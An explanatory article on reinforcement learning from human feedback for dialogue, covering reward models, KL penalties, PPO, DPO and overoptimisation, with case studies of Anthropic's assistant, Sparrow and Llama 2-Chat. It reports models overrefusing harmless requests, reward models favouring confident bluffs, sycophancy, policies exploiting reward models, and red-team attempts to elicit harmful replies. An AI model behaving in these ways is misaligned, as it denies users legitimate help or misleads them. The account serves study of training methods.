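# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for open-ended text and dialogue

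## How human preferences become a training signal for text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. People read the model's replies and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those judgements as a score, and further training then makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, for goals such as a good backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) dates the method's first use on language models to 2019 and names InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, as the standard recipe behind ChatGPT.

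### Text that no program can mark

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write a reply, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fits these probabilities to text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In Lambert's example, a pretrained Llama model was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

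Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn such a model into an assistant. For mathematics and code, they can check outputs automatically by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests. Conversation and story writing have no such check. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a leading model of early 2025, and asks which is better, a question no program can settle. As *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes, such open-ended tasks rarely have one correct answer, and the quality of a reply depends on several things, including factuality, completeness and style. How much each matters varies with the reader and the occasion.

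People can judge an answer even when they cannot specify what makes it good. A core intuition behind the method, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Training on tasks with checkable answers can improve open-ended conversation, but in one study it helped much less than training on chat prompts with a learned reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model (Qwen3-4B-Base) with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies, the untrained model had a win rate of 4.3%. Mathematics prompts with an automatic checker raised it to 29.9%, and chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. The two trained models did equally well on a standard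 mathematics test. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. Mathematics prompts scored by the reward model gave only 34.3%, so the gain came from combining open-ended prompts with a learned reward. An LLM judge scored the open-ended replies, and its scores may agree with the reward model's in ways that people's judgments would not, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of thirty points.

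### The recipe in three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 175 billion parameters, and prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface. Writing tasks made up 45.6% of these prompts, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate such answers. This is ordinary next-token training on a small, curated set of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes two limits of this step: good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to imitate.

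In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model being trained, wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. This step required no new human labels, because a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any number of new replies.

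Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

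InstructGPT had picked up some of its contractors' habits, though. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, which led the reward model to score hedging highly. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by just one contractor.

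### Turning choices into scores

A comparison records which reply won, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

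Suppose a reward model assigns a reward of 1.2 to reply A and 0.4 to reply B. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of judgements will favour A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the reward model to make those choices more probable. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A in the example, the loss is 0.37. If the rater picked B, it is 1.17, and the adjustment that follows brings the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt would change nothing. A reward of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another reply to the same prompt.

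The formula also assumes that everyone judges by the same scale and that their judgments differ only by chance. A 69% majority for reply A could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that 69% strongly like long replies and the rest strongly dislike them. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.8 in both cases. Liu and colleagues treat this as an open statistical problem, since someone has to decide whether the target should be the average taste, a group's taste or a single user's.

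### Reward minus a charge for distance

A policy trained only to raise the reward would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over replies y sampled from the policy for prompt x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that are improbable under the reference model. A larger weight β penalises this divergence more and so keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

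This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to use in an algorithm of their own:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each reply's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total Z so that the probabilities again sum to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies.

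| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Third | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 at a divergence of 0.32. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.76, but the divergence nearly triples, to 0.92, and the first reply becomes rare. A small β therefore reduces variety as well as closeness to the reference model. A reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward, so in this idealised form RLHF reweights what the model could already write.

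Real text has too many possible replies to list, so developers cannot compute Z or read the best policy off a table. Instead, they use several methods that either approximate the best policy or avoid the need to compute it directly.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy writes new replies and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and tokens from replies that beat the estimate become more probable. PPO limits the size of each step to avoid abrupt changes. With Yin and colleagues' setting, raising the probability of a token in a good reply brings no further benefit once it has risen by 20% within the round. PPO works with any reward that can score a finished reply, but it requires constantly generating new text and keeping up to four models in memory (policy, reference,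 reward and value).

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, the policy generates a group of replies to the same prompt, and GRPO measures each reply's reward relative to the others. If four replies earn 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so training makes the last reply more probable and the first less probable. If every reply gets the same score, comparing them provides no training signal. This happens easily on open-ended tasks, where many decent replies may get a judge's top score.

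Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, also drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging the exact solution shows that a reply's reward equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus β × log Z, which is the same for all replies to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the β × log Z term cancels. In the table at β = 1, log(0.53/0.20) is about 0.97 and log(0.18/0.50) is about −1.03. The difference is 2, exactly the gap between the two rewards. The policy can therefore train directly on the comparisons, using its own log-ratios in place of rewards. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the reference model, and generates no text. Lambert credits DPO with 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. Liu and colleagues add that a separate reward model can still be better when comparisons are scarce or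 when Bradley–Terry describes the raters badly.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This needs no training of the policy, but it multiplies the compute for every answer by n and requires running the reward model at the time of use. Best-of-n is convenient for experiments because its divergence from the original model is known in advance. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.64 for four replies and 5.9 for a thousand.

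### Overoptimisation

All of these methods optimise a reward learned from a limited number of judgements. If they optimise it too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls, a problem called overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues list repetition, padding and exaggerated style as its usual symptoms in text.

Measuring reward model overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold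 score rose to a peak and then fell.

The curves followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d × (a − b × d), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The a term is the real gain and the b term is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the fit was d × (a − b × log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

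Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

Quality probably falls because optimisation carries the policy to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable. If the proxy differed from the true reward only by independent random error, with both the reward and the error normally distributed and equally spread, half of any gain in the proxy would be a gain in true reward. The true reward would then always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it drop, so the errors must have more structure than independent noise.

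The KL penalty is the standard remedy for reward model overoptimization, but the evidence for it is weaker than its standard use suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings, but they ran their other experiments without a penalty, as did Yin and colleagues four years later. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

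The safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. The paper's theory puts the right divergence at about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence leaves improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, though for the smallest reward models they do not distinguish the logarithm from its square root. The study selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, without training a policy or using human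 raters.

### Where a conversation fits

The same notation for a prompt and a reply also works for a conversation. The prompt x is the whole history so far, and the reply y is the assistant's next message. For the assistant's fourth message, x contains four messages from the user and three earlier replies. The loss excludes these earlier turns, so the policy learns to use them as context but not to reproduce them.

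Lambert describes two ways of collecting preferences in multi-turn conversations. Usually the rater compares replies only at the last turn. Sometimes the rater chooses a reply at every turn and the conversation continues from it, so one long exchange yields many training prompts. A rater who is also the person chatting may favour replies that agree with them, which is one way sycophancy can enter the data. Whether different people should do the chatting and the rating is unsettled.

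In either arrangement, the reward usually covers only the next reply. Liu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, because each prompt is treated separately and later turns don't count. The fuller formulation adds up the rewards from all turns, multiplying later ones by a discount factor γ for each step. For example, if a user makes a vague request, a confident guess might earn 0.8 at once and 0.2 on the next turn, when the user finds that it missed the point, while a clarifying question might earn 0.3 and then 0.9. Training on the next reply alone favors the guess. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0.98 for the guess and 1.11 for the question, so training on the whole conversation favors the question. This is harder in practice because real users or a user simulator must answer the policy's new messages.

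### Who gives the feedback now

Current practice still uses the parts of the recipe but arranges them differently. In Lambert's rough chronology, the focus moved from supervised fine-tuning in 2023 to DPO in 2024, automatically checked rewards in 2025, and agents and multi-turn training in 2026. Liu and colleagues regard checked rewards as a complement to RLHF because the checks measure correctness but not tone, helpfulness or style.

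The largest change is in who judges. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 7* that human data was at first the only reliable source, but model-written data took over once models of GPT-4's class arrived, because it was cheaper and faster. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what mix of human and AI judgements their newest models use. The publisher Manning's summary of the textbook's chapter on synthetic data gives the rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. The difference matters for everything above because collecting more comparisons averages out noise but not a shared bias.

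An LLM judge can also score replies against a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Rubric scoring takes several calls to the judge for every reply, as *PaperGym* (2026) points out, and a policy can still exploit the judge's blind spots.

| Feedback | What it records | Who supplies it | What it costs |
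|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two replies to the same prompt is better | Paid raters; sometimes users to whom an app shows two replies | Raters' time, instructions and supervision; about $500,000 for a small contract with a data company, according to Lambert |
| Rating | A score for one reply, such as 1 to 7 | Paid raters, sometimes users | Raters' time, plus effort to make different raters use the scale alike |
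| Rule violation | Yes or no: the reply gives harmful advice, invents facts or breaks some other stated rule | Paid raters | Writing the rules, and reading many replies to find rare violations |
| User signal | A thumbs-up, a heart reaction, continuing to chat | Users, in the course of ordinary use | Almost nothing per signal, but it takes a running product, and the link to quality is loose |
| LLM judge | A comparison or score | A large language model with instructions from the developer | Computing time, a fraction of the price of human labels; the judge's biases enter the reward |
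| Rubric | Scores on a written list of criteria | Experts or a language model write the list; an LLM judge usually applies it | Writing the criteria, then several judge calls per reply |

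## Paid raters compare replies: Anthropic's assistant, Sparrow and Llama 2-Chat

The contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT worked largely from prompts customers had typed into a web page. A dialogue system also needs judgements of replies within a conversation, where each reply depends on what came before and affects what the user says next. Between April 2022 and July 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta each trained a dialogue system and published how they had collected the feedback. The models are long out of date, but the accounts are still useful because, according to Lambert, collecting comparisons well is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

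### Two replies at every turn

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose chat because people find it familiar and because almost any text task can be phrased as a request to an assistant. In Anthropic's interface, a crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies and chose one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and the worker's next message produced two more replies. One conversation yielded about four comparisons. The two replies could come from the same model or from different ones, so the choices also showed which model people preferred.

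Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply and told them that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise let them decide what the words meant. Early on, roughly 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, supplied about 80% of the data, so the "human preferences" in this dataset are largely the tastes of a few dozen people at most. Anthropic decided whom to keep by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge well. It did not select them by how often their choices matched anyone else's. When its researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

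The crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or for help with a task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. They tried to get the model to produce insults or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The reward model then learnt to score the other reply higher.

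| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model, with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model's best reply out of several (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic had trained the starting model to behave as if its prompt always contained sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. All further training relied on comparisons between replies. Unlike InstructGPT, the model was not trained to imitate answers written by contractors.

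### Fresh conversations every week

The last row of the table addresses a weakness in the first. A reward model trained only on replies from a weak model has few examples of good ones. Anthropic therefore put its newest policy into the interface, collected comparisons of its replies, added them to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF narrows the range of a model's replies, so Anthropic kept several versions in the interface at once to preserve some variety.

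The crowdworkers' judgements became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model correctly predicted their choice in 74% of comparisons of replies from the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-16 sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF models.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the weekly data to the earlier one. The later assistant also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two policies. One learnt from about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of the starting model's replies, and the other from the same number drawn equally from the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that comparisons of better replies are more useful for training. It is weaker evidence for the weekly cycle, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16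 sampling, which needs no retrained policy. The crowdworkers also changed over the project and probably got better at comparing replies.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues caution against extending this result to real tasks.

### Reward and the square root of divergence

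For the reinforcement learning, Anthropic used PPO on 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of them. The KL penalty was usually less than 0.1, because β was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100. A reward difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, and Bai and colleagues suspect that they could have left the penalty out.

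During much of the training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. A short argument makes this plausible. Call the size of the change in the policy δ. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it has its minimum there, and near a minimum a smooth quantity grows with the square: KL ≈ c × δ². Nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for reward, so there is no reason for the reward to be at a peak, and a small change moves it in proportion: gain ≈ k × δ. Substituting one into the other gives

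gain in reward ≈ (k / √c) × √KL

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. If a policy gains 1 at a divergence of 4, it should gain 2 at 16 and 3 at 36. Bai and colleagues suggest using the line to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. They also guess that while the line stays straight, training only selects among things the model could already write, and that new skills would show up as a departure from the line.

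However, the reward on that line is the reward model's own score. To test how reliable that score was, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did, an early case of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with their gold model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

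### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on red-teaming comparisons, meaning that it systematically scored the wrong reply higher. A model trained mainly on red-teaming comparisons did the same on helpfulness ones. This makes sense because a full and willing answer wins a helpfulness comparison but is often the worst answer to give someone planning a robbery. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learnt to distinguish the two situations, and larger ones depended less on the exact mixture.

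The policies had more trouble. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. Refusing is easy to learn because a policy only has to recognise a dangerous request and write something like "I can't answer that".

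The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Red-teamers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so by the third turn both candidate replies belonged to an exchange that had already gone wrong. The data showed many examples of what not to write but almost no skilful answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to be a "hostage negotiator" that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it, but the reward model's training comparisons included no such reply beyond the first turn. They partly repaired the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning. They also advised others to let red-teamers choose the better reply, although in early trials some crowdworkers were confused by having to provoke harmful replies while rewarding harmless ones.

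For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial assistants on human comparisons for helpfulness alone, then used AI feedback to train for harmlessness. It compared the resulting models with ones trained on human harmlessness labels.

Honesty had a simpler problem, in that crowdworkers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies with broken web links. On a separate test of hand-written pairs, the reward model chose the intended reply 86% of the time, but its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst of them, the favoured reply said that the American electoral college has 270 electors (it has 538). Anthropic's researchers had written that reply themselves, so it was unlike the model-written text in the training data, but a reward model that prefers confident errors to "I don't know" could still teach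 an assistant to bluff.

### Rules and evidence in Sparrow

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presents Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search Google and show the passage it relied on. Study participants saw several answers to the same question, some with evidence and some without, and chose the one they liked most. The reward model trained on these choices also learnt when an answer needs evidence.

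DeepMind assessed harm with a list of plain-language rules instead of asking generally which reply was worse. The rules forbade, among other things, threats, hateful or insulting comments, some kinds of harmful advice and pretending to be a person. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, and raters judged compliance with each rule separately. DeepMind used these conversations to train a second reward model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule. Reinforcement learning then used this model together with the first, which estimates how much people like a reply.

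A yes-or-no judgement about a rule can show that both replies are unacceptable, which a comparison can't. Suppose a user asks how to hotwire a car and both replies explain it, one in more detail. In a comparison the vaguer reply wins and training pushes the policy towards it, even though a rule judgement would mark both as violations. Such pairs are common. In the safety data that Meta later collected for Llama 2-Chat, both replies were unsafe in 35% of comparisons. Asking about one rule at a time also shows the developer which rule a reply broke, whereas Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons record only which reply was worse.

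Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow model got it to break a rule 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. These rates depend on the participants' effort and skill, so they are useful for comparing the two models but are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

When participants asked factual questions, they judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. This is a lower standard than correctness, since an answer can meet it by quoting a page that is wrong. DeepMind chose it because even experts find it difficult to verify Sparrow's answers, whereas anyone can check whether a quoted passage supports a claim. The standard improves on Anthropic's setting, where a reply could win a comparison by including a dead link. Sparrow still sometimes invented facts and gave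 off-topic answers.

The rules cover only the harms that somebody thought to write down. DeepMind called its list preliminary and wanted experts and affected groups to help write a better one. The rules also don't penalize unnecessary refusals. An assistant that refuses everything breaks no rule, so only the preference comparisons train it to be useful.

### Llama 2-Chat and the strength of a preference

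Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the dialogues averaged 3.9 turns. Meta had first paid annotators to write example answers, but it stopped at 27,540. Its researchers checked 180 examples, found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and moved the effort to comparisons.

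For each pair, the annotator chose a reply and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or the annotator was unsure). Anthropic's interface had asked for the strength of preference too, but Anthropic only used it to drop the weakest cases. Meta put it into the reward model's loss as a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Meta tested a set of small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest) and a set of large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). Suppose the chosen reply has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Without a margin, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator rated the chosen reply significantly better, the loss rises to 0.80 with the small margin and 2.31 with the large one. The two scores are already in the right order, but the margin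 makes training push them further apart when the preference is stronger.

| Reward model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Significantly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin improved the reward model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point overall. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which can make PPO unstable. Accuracy depended far more on how different the replies were. When annotators saw almost no difference, the reward model did little better than chance, and such pairs became more common from batch to batch as Llama 2-Chat improved. Even so, accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting it.

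### Two reward models and five rounds

Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each. On helpfulness pairs where raters judged one reply significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with the raters 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the corresponding safety pairs, the safety model agreed 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

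Meta left out of the safety data every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. It believed that people would also find the safer reply better, even though the annotators' choices in these comparisons contradicted that belief.

During PPO, Meta used the safety model's score as the reward if the prompt had been tagged as risky or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness model's score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies, so the method had to rely on the prompt tags to cover the rest.

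Meta trained five successive versions. The first ones used only rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning on the winning replies. Only the 70-billion-parameter model sampled replies this way, and the smaller models were fine-tuned on its winning replies. The third version trained solely on samples from the second and got worse at some things, such as rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added back the best samples from all earlier rounds, which solved the problem. In the last stage, it applied PPO after rejection sampling. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. For the largest model, each step took about 330 seconds, so the whole run took between 18 and 37 hours. Each round also needed new comparisons of the newest model's replies, for the same reason as at Anthropic.

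In Meta's human evaluation, raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie. Both models received the same system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. When Meta removed it for ChatGPT, raters preferred Llama 2-Chat on 44% of prompts. Since this one change raised Llama 2-Chat's share by eight points, the original 3.5-point lead is weak evidence that it was the better model.

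The tendency to refuse too much also reappeared in Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues held about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but averages can easily hide a fault concentrated in a few unusual prompts. The models trained on more safety data had also become warier of harmless requests, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Wrong refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%. They were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, and they increased with the amount of safety data.

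### Ghost Attention

Early versions of Llama 2-Chat also had a fault that showed only over several turns. Told at the start to play a public figure or to answer briefly, they complied at first and then forgot. Meta's remedy, Ghost Attention, works by altering the training data:

1. Take an existing dialogue of several turns and an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon".
2. Attach the instruction to every one of the user's messages, and let the latest model write a reply. With the reminder right in front of it, the model complies.
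3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the same reply from this shortened history. Leave all earlier turns out of the loss, because the assistant's old messages did not follow the instruction and the model should not learn to copy them.

The model thus learns to act as though someone had repeated the instruction at every turn. Meta tested this by assigning a hobby or a persona in the first message and asking about it later. Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With it, the model answered correctly every time up to turn 20, where the test ended. The training instructions also included hobbies and public figures, so the perfect score shows that the model remembers familiar kinds of instruction. For unfamiliar kinds, such as answering only in haiku,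 Touvron and colleagues give individual examples.

Meta built a separate fix for this problem with long conversations, called Ghost Attention. It is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output, added after the third round of RLHF, and it used no comparisons from annotators. Meta needed this fix even though it trained Llama 2-Chat on more than a million comparisons in all, most of them from conversations of several turns.

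### Judging the next reply

In all three systems, raters judged one reply at a time, so a confident answer that won its comparison still counted as the better one even if the user discovered a mistake in it later in the conversation. Lambert points out that Anthropic's interface also allowed a rating of the whole conversation, but the reward model learnt from the individual comparisons. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their evaluation, which scored only the last reply of each conversation. They suggest asking people to complete a task with the model and then rate the whole experience.

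Judging turn by turn makes sense because a single rating for ten replies does not show which of them earned it, while a comparison isolates one reply with everything before it held constant. Two whole conversations are also hard to compare fairly, because the user's messages diverge as soon as the first replies differ. The person chatting more or less has to do the judging, since waiting for someone else to choose each reply would hold up the conversation.

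Choosing a reply at each turn also affects which conversations end up in the data. Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues always continued from the reply the worker preferred, so they contain fewer cases where the assistant has to recover from its own bad answer. The red-teaming dialogues have the opposite bias. Reinforcement learning on single replies does not correct either bias.

### How developers buy comparisons now

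As of 2026, according to Lambert, developers still receive comparisons in weekly batches. A developer contracts with a data company, for perhaps six weeks if the contract is small, and they agree on long, detailed instructions. Developers use the first weeks to calibrate the instructions, and they discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. The replies should still come from the developer's own current models, which makes timing difficult. Data companies schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a team whose model is not ready may have to keep collecting comparisons of replies it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that they never used for a final model.

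Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, rather than loosely instructed crowdworkers like Anthropic's. People also do other post-training work, mainly writing prompts and setting tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many newcomers skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or an existing reward model.

Developers release little of the data they buy, partly because standard contracts often forbid it. The largest recent public collections of human comparisons come from NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) covers a range of tasks and languages. According to Lambert, no developer has yet released an open model with all of its human preference data and a description of how the data was collected.

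## User behaviour as reward in Chai's chatbots and Meta AI

People paid to compare responses are rarely the people who will use the product. A company with a running chatbot can also get feedback from its users, because its logs record when they laugh, complain, ask for a different reply, tap a heart or leave. These signals cost little to collect but are harder to interpret than a rater's choice. A user may leave a chat because it was dull or because they had something else to do.

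### Laughter and sentiment in a fixed log

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and logged 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. From this log they computed several rewards:

- **Sentiment:** a separate model predicted which emojis would suit the user's message, and cheerful emojis raised the score. A related reward went to conversations in which the user's mood improved.
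- **Engagement:** the number of turns in the conversation, and the number of words in the user's answer.
- **Laughter:** how often "ha" appeared in the answer.
- **Similarity:** how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message.
- **Questions:** half a point for a question word in the bot's reply and half for a question mark.

The last of these needs no reaction from the user at all, so a bot can earn it whenever it likes.

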